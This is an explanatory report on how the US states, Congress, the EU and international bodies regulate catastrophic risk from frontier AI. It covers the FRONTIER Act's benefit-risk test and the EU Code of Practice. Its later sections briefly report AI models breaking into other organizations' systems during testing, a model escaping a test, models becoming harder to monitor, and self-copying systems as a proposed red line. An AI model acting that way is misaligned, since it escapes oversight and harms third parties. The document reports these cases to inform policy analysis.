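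Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but private groups are suing under the unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other advocacy groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. States without a frontier AI law have also acted. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint demand by 15 states.

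### How far a state can regulate developers elsewhere

A state law on frontier AI affects companies and users outside the state. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this a limit on state laws that applies even when Congress has not acted. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Under it, a state generally may not favor its own businesses over those of other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

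*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the cost fell mainly on farmers who could not vote there. The producers argued that a state may not control conduct beyond its borders. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that as a general rule, because many ordinary state laws affect behavior elsewhere. The producers also lost their claim under the *Pike* test, by five to four. But a majority preserved the test in some form, so a sufficiently burdensome law could still fail it.

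The three frontier AI laws look fairly safe under *Ross*. They treat developers from every state alike, and publishing a framework costs a large company little. A strict limit on catastrophic risk would be more vulnerable, because a developer would have to make its model safer for everyone or withdraw it from the state. The pork producers in *Ross* could keep some pigs in larger pens just for the California market. The state would answer that a pandemic or a cyberattack would harm its own residents wherever the model was developed. No court has yet weighed these arguments for a frontier AI law.

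A state law is more vulnerable in court if it regulates a company with no connection to the state. Under *Ross*, a law may still be open to challenge if it directly controls transactions that take place wholly elsewhere, such as a Texas developer's sale to a customer in Ohio. New York limited its act to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state, which may help it survive legal challenges, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The risk is lower for California in practice because several of the largest developers have their headquarters there.

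Disclosure laws face other constitutional objections. xAI sued over a separate California law that makes AI companies disclose their training data, arguing that the law destroys its trade secrets (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). SB 53 is less exposed to this argument because it lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. California could still face a forced-speech objection, like the one that defeated its glyphosate warnings, if it told companies to describe their models as dangerous when they disagreed.

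The states resist federal attempts to displace their laws, but Illinois has barred its cities and counties from regulating AI, and California blocks new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

California's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal requirements instead. If it fails to meet them, it also violates SB 53, so the state can still enforce the duty to report. This option does not cover safety frameworks, so a federal rule on those would replace California's only if it preempted state law.

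## Federal bills and orders on frontier AI

The United States has no federal law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, but the leading House bill would define how much of that risk is acceptable. The standard in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This is a benefit-risk test, as in drug approval, and it sets no upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

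Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with two more members of each party. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### Who would do what under the FRONTIER Act

The bill defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as the three state laws but uses different coverage thresholds. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three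 years would also need an independent verification organization to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

| Task | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Define acceptable risk | Congress, through the benefit-risk test |
| Choose capability thresholds | The developer, within minimum requirements from the Commerce Department |
| Decide whether to release a model | The developer |
| Judge whether safeguards meet the test | A verifier that the developer hires and the Commerce Department licenses |
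| Stop a dangerous model | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
| Enforce the duties | The US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Compensate victims | Mostly state courts, under general law |

A developer would not need permission to release a model. The developer's framework would have to describe the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how the company decides on release and internal use. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, so it could reject a threshold as lax as xAI's 49% lying rate. California's law does not set minimum requirements.

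The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards satisfy the benefit-risk test. This goes further than the yearly compliance audit in Illinois. If the verifier finds a weakness, it recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do in response, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. Both the recommendations and the opinion go to the Commerce Department.

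A developer that refuses to hire a verifier, denies it access or misrepresents its response faces a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no fine for failing the benefit-risk test. If a verifier concluded that a model's dangers outweighed its benefits and the developer disagreed, the model could stay on the market unless the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order.

Each applicant for a verifier's license would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Commerce Department would decide whether they were adequate. Two licensed verifiers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer might look for the more lenient one. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and a verifier can lose its license if the models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. But if a verifier approves a model with a one-in-200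 chance of causing a disaster, usually no disaster will occur to reveal the mistake. Lawsuits wouldn't put much pressure on verifiers either, because the bill makes verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe unless a seriously injured victim, or the family of someone who died, proves willful misconduct.

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison. Because the power covers internal use, it would apply to testing incidents like the Hugging Face breach. The power works more like a vehicle recall than an aircraft certificate, since the government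 must show a danger before it can intervene.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes this office in a single line of its definitions. The bill appropriates no money for the office, and the fees charged to developers would cover only the cost of registering them. An understaffed office would have to rely on the verifiers' judgment, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's when it certified the 737 MAX.

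The under secretary could raise the coverage thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If better methods let someone train an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to it.

### The benefit-risk test in numbers

Suppose a developer expects a new model to produce $200 billion of benefits in its first year, through faster medical research, cheaper software and so on. The developer also estimates a 0.5% chance that the model will help someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people that year. It values each life at $13 million, close to the Department of Transportation's figure:

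1,000,000 deaths × $13 million = $13 trillion

$13 trillion × 0.5% = $65 billion expected loss

The benefits exceed the expected loss by $135 billion, so the model passes. But a probability of 0.5%, or one in 200, is 50 times a limit of one in 10,000 per year. The table shows how other probability estimates would change the result.

| Chance of the pandemic in a year | Expected loss | Benefit-risk test | Compared with a limit of one in 10,000 |
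|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1.3 billion | Passes | At the limit |
| 0.5% | $65 billion | Passes | 50 times the limit |
| 1.5% | $195 billion | Passes | 150 times the limit |
| 2% | $260 billion | Fails | 200 times the limit |

The model fails once the probability exceeds about one in 65, or 1.5%. A verifier would have to distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance of an event that has never happened, and reasonable experts could easily disagree by more than that.

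The test also allows more risk from a model with greater expected benefits. If those benefits were $1 trillion, the model would pass with a risk of up to one in 13. The most capable models will probably have both the greatest benefits and the greatest dangers, so the permitted risk would tend to grow as the technology improves.

There is a serious argument for accepting the risk in the example. At $13 million per life, $200 billion is worth as much as saving about 15,000 lives, while the pandemic risk amounts to an expected 5,000 deaths. A fixed limit would keep the model off the market, and the $200 billion in benefits would be lost. Whether that is a mistake depends largely on whether a one-in-200 chance of a million deaths is worse than 5,000 certain deaths. Regulators of major accidents often treat it as much worse, as in the Dutch guide values.

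The test also doesn't require a developer to take every sensible precaution. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would halve the chance of the pandemic, reducing the expected loss by $32.5 billion. HSE's principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable would almost certainly require it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model would pass without it, and verifiers don't have to recommend corrections beyond those a model needs to pass.

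Whether a model passes depends largely on what counts as a benefit, which the bill does not define. If competitors already sell similar models, the new one might add only $40 billion to existing benefits. It would then fail, because the expected loss is $65 billion, but it would pass if the developer counted the full $200 billion. The bill also does not specify how to value a life or whether to count benefits and deaths abroad.

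The Commerce Department could answer some of these questions in its rules for verifiers. It could probably require verifiers to report a probability and give extra weight to very large disasters. But a rule that rejected every model with a reported probability above one in 10,000 would be hard to defend in court, because Congress would have told the department to accept a model whose benefits outweigh its risks.

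The secretary might be able to use the emergency power to suspend the model in the example even though it passes the test, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending," without mentioning benefits. The verifier, however, must refer a model to the secretary only if it both fails the test and poses an imminent risk.

### The sponsors' case and the main objections

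The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want a single national standard that applies mainly to the largest companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasts uniform rules with a "fifty-state patchwork". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, argues that tying coverage to AI spending spares startups. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls the bill imperfect but wants something that can pass this Congress and get the president's signature.

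Differences among state laws are not yet very burdensome, because California, New York and Illinois follow a common template. They could become so if many states wrote different audit rules or if one revived the bans on unreasonable risk that California and New York dropped. The federal government also has better intelligence than the states about who is trying to build weapons, which is a good argument that the sponsors do not stress.

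Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that opposed using California's law as a national standard, credits the bill with improvements. But in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its president, Brad Carson, objects that the bill lets AI companies do the cost-benefit analysis on releasing a high-risk model, even though they have a strong incentive to release it. Licensed verifiers would partly address this by checking the analysis of the very largest developers, but they could not block a release, and a developer with $4 billion in revenue over three years would not need a verifier.

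Carson also objects to the timing. The bill would preempt state laws immediately, but the market for verifiers will take years to develop. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, then an unspecified period to license the first verifier. Developers would then have another year to hire one. Even if licensing took no time, assessments might not begin until 18 months after the law took effect. Developers would also have a year to publish their federal frameworks, during which states could no longer enforce their own disclosure laws.

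The bill sets no expiry date for preemption and gives whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations. ARI also warns that courts might apply the preemption clause to ordinary safety laws for patients and consumers. This is plausible because the clause covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model, and its section on incident reporting includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting these to catastrophes. A state law requiring makers of diagnostic software to report injuries to patients might therefore be preempted.

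Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the sponsors' June draft but endorsed the July bill (Capitol Releases). Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, said the bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing rules "should inspire confidence" (Capitol Releases). AVERI's support for the auditing rules carries a little less weight because the bill would create a market for the work AVERI promotes.

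### What states could still do

The preemption clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. "New" could mean only duties that states adopt later, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. A court would have to decide whether to follow the summary or the word's ordinary meaning.

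A state limit on risk does not clearly fall into any of these areas. Suppose California prohibited the release of any model with more than a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The law would not require a developer to disclose, audit or report anything, so the express clause might leave the law in force. But the state could not make developers submit the test results or outside assessments it would need to enforce the limit. The state also could not require a permit, because the clause covers approvals that a state makes a condition of release.

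A developer would still have a strong argument that such a limit was an obstacle to Congress's purpose. Congress would have chosen to weigh benefits against risks, whereas California would reject models regardless of their benefits. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Geier*, the airbag case. But the outcome is hard to predict, because the federal government had made a deliberate choice about airbags, and under the FRONTIER Act no federal official would have approved the model.

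States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate businesses and people that use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. California's public nuisance and unfair competition claims against OpenAI would therefore probably survive. States would have no say in the federal standard, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive federal incident reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules. A suit by the US attorney general would put the states' suits on hold.

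### Attempts to displace state laws before the bill

Congress had earlier considered preemption without any federal standard to replace the state laws. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Later that year, Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill but failed.

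President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. In it, he directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money.

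An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution, a treaty or a federal law. Days after the order, Alan Butler, who leads the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president lacked the authority to eliminate state laws. The order calls for federal lawyers to argue, among other things, that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win after *Ross*, the California pork case.

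Colorado's 2024 AI Act mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, not catastrophic risk. The developer xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, but Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new law, which relies on notices to consumers, dropped many safety and testing requirements. The suits may not have been decisive, since the legislature was already under pressure to change the act, but the administration got much of what it wanted.

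In a legislative framework of March 20, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC cannot preempt state law. The FTC's position is weaker than Monsanto's was in the Roundup case, because Congress had expressly barred states from requiring different pesticide labels and has passed nothing comparable about AI.

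### The June draft and the action against Fable 5

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed another order, on AI and cybersecurity. *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the order's approach as voluntary. The order provides for government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, and expressly rejects mandatory licensing. The government could therefore learn about a model's dangers before the public does, but the order gives it no new power to refuse a release.

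Two days later, Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The 269-page draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would have left in place state laws on how people use and deploy AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, but in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the policy group Future of Privacy Forum considered its frontier rules the most important part for many companies.

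In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The article also reported that the draft would not override frontier laws states had already passed. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft would override some state laws, and that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

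The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act. They replaced a broad three-year freeze on regulating development with a narrower prohibition with no end date. A state that wants to regulate how companies train models might prefer the new version. A state that mainly wants to require disclosure might have done better under the old version, because it would have regained that power after three years.

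Also in June, the administration took an export-control action against Anthropic's model Fable 5. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and people. They can limit who gets access to a model, but they don't set a general standard for how much potential harm to the public is acceptable.

LawAI, a legal research institute, was probably referring to this episode in a commentary on the June draft. It argued that even if the government's decision was right, officials had apparently been surprised and had improvised with powers not designed for frontier AI. It also said the affected company had received no due process. LawAI wanted Congress to pass legislation to fix this as soon as possible.

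Under the FRONTIER Act, emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get a written explanation, a hearing within weeks, and the right to challenge a final order in court. The government could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping a valuable technology from a rival country, but those reasons may be hard to separate from catastrophic risk. For example, a model that helps a foreign military attack computer networks could also help a criminal do so.

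### The Senate talks and the turn toward a floor

The Senate negotiators considered a stronger federal role than the House bill provides. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

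A duty of care generally requires a company to take the precautions a reasonable company would take. Such a duty could require the $1 billion safeguard in the earlier example, which the benefit-risk test does not. But it lets a regulator or court decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable, and under this draft states could not have set a stricter limit.

A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 (ARI, 2026). The groups asked Congress to empower the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. This combination resembles how factory air pollution is regulated.

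The Senate talks stalled, and September ended with a voluntary accord instead of a statute. Such an accord cannot preempt state law, and a company that breaks it faces no statutory penalty. In its letter, the coalition had welcomed recent voluntary commitments to transparency but objected that they reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

In November, Democrats won control of the House beginning in January 2027, and proposals to preserve stronger state laws gained support. On November 19, Trahan published a new section-by-section summary that called for "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast describes this as a rewrite of the leading House bill.

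On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah outlined a separate bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and give the government emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to adopt their own safeguards. The announcement does not specify a maximum probability of catastrophe. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

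A federal floor requires somebody to decide which state laws are more protective than federal law, which is easy in some cases. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than California's 15 days, so it would override California's deadline. If Congress set a risk limit of one in 10,000, a state limit of one in 100,000 would clearly be stricter.

The benefit-risk test makes the comparison harder. A state that rejected the hypothetical model because of its one-in-200 chance of causing a pandemic would protect people from that risk but deny them the medical research. Drug law has the same problem, as the dispute over West Virginia's abortion ban showed. Congress could avoid some of this problem by comparing how well each law protects people from catastrophes and ignoring the benefits they lose.

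Congress would also have to decide whether to compare state and federal laws provision by provision or as a whole. Suppose a state requires monthly safety reports but sets lower fines than federal law. If each provision is compared separately, the state could keep its monthly reports and the federal fines would apply. If the laws are compared as a whole, the state might lose both its reports and its fines. The Clean Air Act uses the whole-law comparison for California's car standards.

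None of the November proposals is likely to become law before the current Congress ends in early January. If both chambers have not passed the FRONTIER Act by then, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A new version with a floor would need either the signature of a president who has asked for a minimally burdensome standard or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

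## The European Union and international bodies on frontier AI

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep some AI risks at an acceptable level but does not express that level as a number. The EU adopted the act in 2024 and is applying it in stages. The act has one set of rules for AI systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Under both, the company is the first to decide what risk is acceptable. For general-purpose models, the European Commission has been able to challenge that decision since August 2026.

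### Who judges a high-risk system

Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores exams or helps to run a power grid. It requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". That sentence doesn't specify who judges, but in practice it is the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, because the provider has to run the risk management process. The wording closely follows the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, under which manufacturers are also expected to write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

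The AI Act requires an outside assessment before sale for some biometric systems and for products that already needed one, such as medical devices with significant risks. A company that sells hiring or exam software can assess its own product, though national authorities can inspect it later. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

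The act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The risk management standard will probably describe a process, since a single risk limit could hardly suit both exam software and a power grid.

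Private standards bodies were late with the standards, a main reason the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Most of these rules were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2027. The 2026 amendments, called the AI Omnibus, moved the first date to December 2, 2027, and the second to August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

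The academic article *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable residual risk" using the British principle that a company must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This would give authorities a reason to demand a cheap safeguard the provider had left out. But Article 9 has no equivalent of the line above which HSE treats a risk as unacceptable.

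Article 9 applies to a frontier model mainly when someone builds it into a high-risk system. It does little to address the risk of a chatbot helping someone make a weapon, which falls under Article 55.

### How the Code of Practice defines acceptable risk

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm linked to the most advanced capabilities. Their developers must test them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the coverage threshold in the three American state laws. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

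Article 55 does not specify how much systemic risk may remain. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, offers developers a way to comply. It asks them to take these steps:

1. Write a safety framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy.
2. Identify the model's systemic risks, always including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
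3. Estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, or just a word such as "moderate".
4. Define measurable risk tiers for each of these risks, based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable.
5. Compare the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around.
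6. Proceed only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Otherwise, add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and withhold, restrict or recall the model if necessary.
7. Send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The sixth step goes beyond the American state laws, which contain no such ban, but the developer still chooses the tiers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide how much risk is acceptable but must do so in advance, so they can't quietly adjust their tolerance just before a release.

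In the earlier biological-weapon scenario, a model that raised a group's chance of success by one percentage point carried a yearly risk of one in 10,000. Suppose one developer sets its tier at one percentage point and another sets it at ten, which allows a yearly risk of one in 1,000. Both tiers are measurable, so both could satisfy the fourth step if the developers justified them. The safety margin would make each tier somewhat stricter. For instance, if tests might detect only half of a model's real ability, the first developer should stop at a measured increase of half a percentage point. The AI Office could tell the second developer that its justification is inadequate, but the code contains no figure to settle the disagreement.

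The code doesn't require the AI Office's approval before a release. The office receives the full report by the day the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the developer is acting in good faith and sends a shorter version first.

After release, developers must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

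By early August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the AI Office by other means that they do.

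### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

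The Commission can also remove a model from the market. A spokesman said on September 11 that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No set probability of harm triggers a recall. The Commission would have to argue that a particular model was too dangerous, much as NHTSA does with a defective car.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests about incidents in which their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in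 *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

These cases have exposed a possible gap in the law. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that this puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. The code also covers systemic risk during development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the act. If the lawyers are right, the EU can recall a dangerous model after release but can do little about one that escapes during a test. The Commission could reply that an escape shows whether a company's safeguards for its released models are adequate. That argument would be stronger if the company used the same safeguards in testing.

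In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Formal investigations could open as early as December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). By early December, the AI Office had not fined a developer or recalled a model.

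The AI Office has limited capacity. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. The experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents in October.

An open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk, warned that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' reports about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those reports, for example by verifying test results and the computing power used in training.

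### What member states can still decide

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the EU treaty, so member states generally cannot add stricter requirements on matters it covers. The act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. If France considered a frontier model too dangerous, it could ask the Commission to act but could not itself recall the model under the act.

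National authorities have more power over high-risk systems. Once the rules apply, an authority that finds a system dangerous can order the company to fix or withdraw it, even if the system meets every requirement of the act. The authority must inform the Commission, which decides whether the order was justified. This resembles the REACH safeguard clause that France used against paper insulation. But many countries are not ready to use such powers. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had notified the Commission of a single contact point for enforcement, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

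The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Each government therefore decides how much risk to accept from a model that only its military uses.

A member state may also be able to act under a different law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about four weeks. The authority relied on privacy law and made no finding about catastrophic risk. California likewise relied on grounds other than safety when it blocked new nuclear plants.

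National courts will hear most claims for compensation. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to adopt a revised EU directive that makes companies liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of negligence. Countries may not make these rules stricter or more lenient, but national negligence law still applies.

### International efforts and the missing number

No international body sets a limit on risk from frontier AI, and none has a role like ICAO's in aviation. Since 2023, governments, companies, researchers and standards bodies have tried several other approaches:

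| Effort | Numerical risk limit | Who would verify compliance | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | None | The companies, with outside help if they choose | Leading developers signed | A few developers signed |
| OECD discussion in Paris (2025) | None | Nobody, since it made no rules | OECD member | Not an OECD member |
| Call for red lines (2025) | None | Not settled | Government opposes central control of AI | Government has made no commitment |
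| ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard (2023) | None | Private certifiers | Helps to write the standards | Helps to write the standards |
| Manchester Compact (proposed in 2026) | None so far | Independent experts, not yet named | G20 member, has not agreed | G20 member, has not agreed |

The Seoul commitments came closest to calling for a risk tolerance. In May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. The signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks.

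By late 2025, only 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework as promised, and none of the Chinese signatories had. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris deadline. None of the 12 stated an acceptable probability of harm, so "intolerable" had no common meaning. The commitments include no penalty for breaking them.

Governments made a parallel promise in Seoul. The EU and twenty-seven countries, including the United States but not China, agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks and to develop proposals before the Paris summit, but no common threshold followed.

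The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, and Britain's AI Security Institute held an expert discussion at the summit between people from the nuclear and aviation industries and representatives of Google DeepMind, Meta, SaferAI and the EU's AI Office. The OECD had already surveyed experts on the subject. According to the OECD's summary, some participants doubted that aviation's one-in-a-billion risk threshold had a ready equivalent for AI, because frontier models change constantly, have many uses and have little accident history. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds.

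The reply has some force because the British aviation figure was also based partly on guesswork, although it at least started from an accident record. The participants also warned that a probability can hide the value judgments behind it, and they left open what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

Another approach is to prohibit certain uses or behaviors outright. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. Days later, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. Governments had not agreed on international red lines by early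 December 2026.

A red line looks simpler than a risk tolerance because nobody has to choose an acceptable number of deaths. Red lines work for some uses of AI. For example, an inspector can check whether a country's launch procedures require a human decision. They work less well for a model's behavior, because tests cannot prove that a model will never copy itself. Tests can only show that it probably does so less often than some rate, and someone would still have to decide whether that rate was low enough.

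International technical standards don't set an acceptable level of risk either. The main one, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organization should manage AI risks and requires it to set its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. A private certifier checks that the organization has and follows these criteria, as an auditor will in Illinois. American and Chinese experts both work on these standards, probably because agreeing on a process commits neither country to a limit.

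### Britain's Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the newest international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", on November 30, 2026. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and wants the group's members to agree to the compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks, and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

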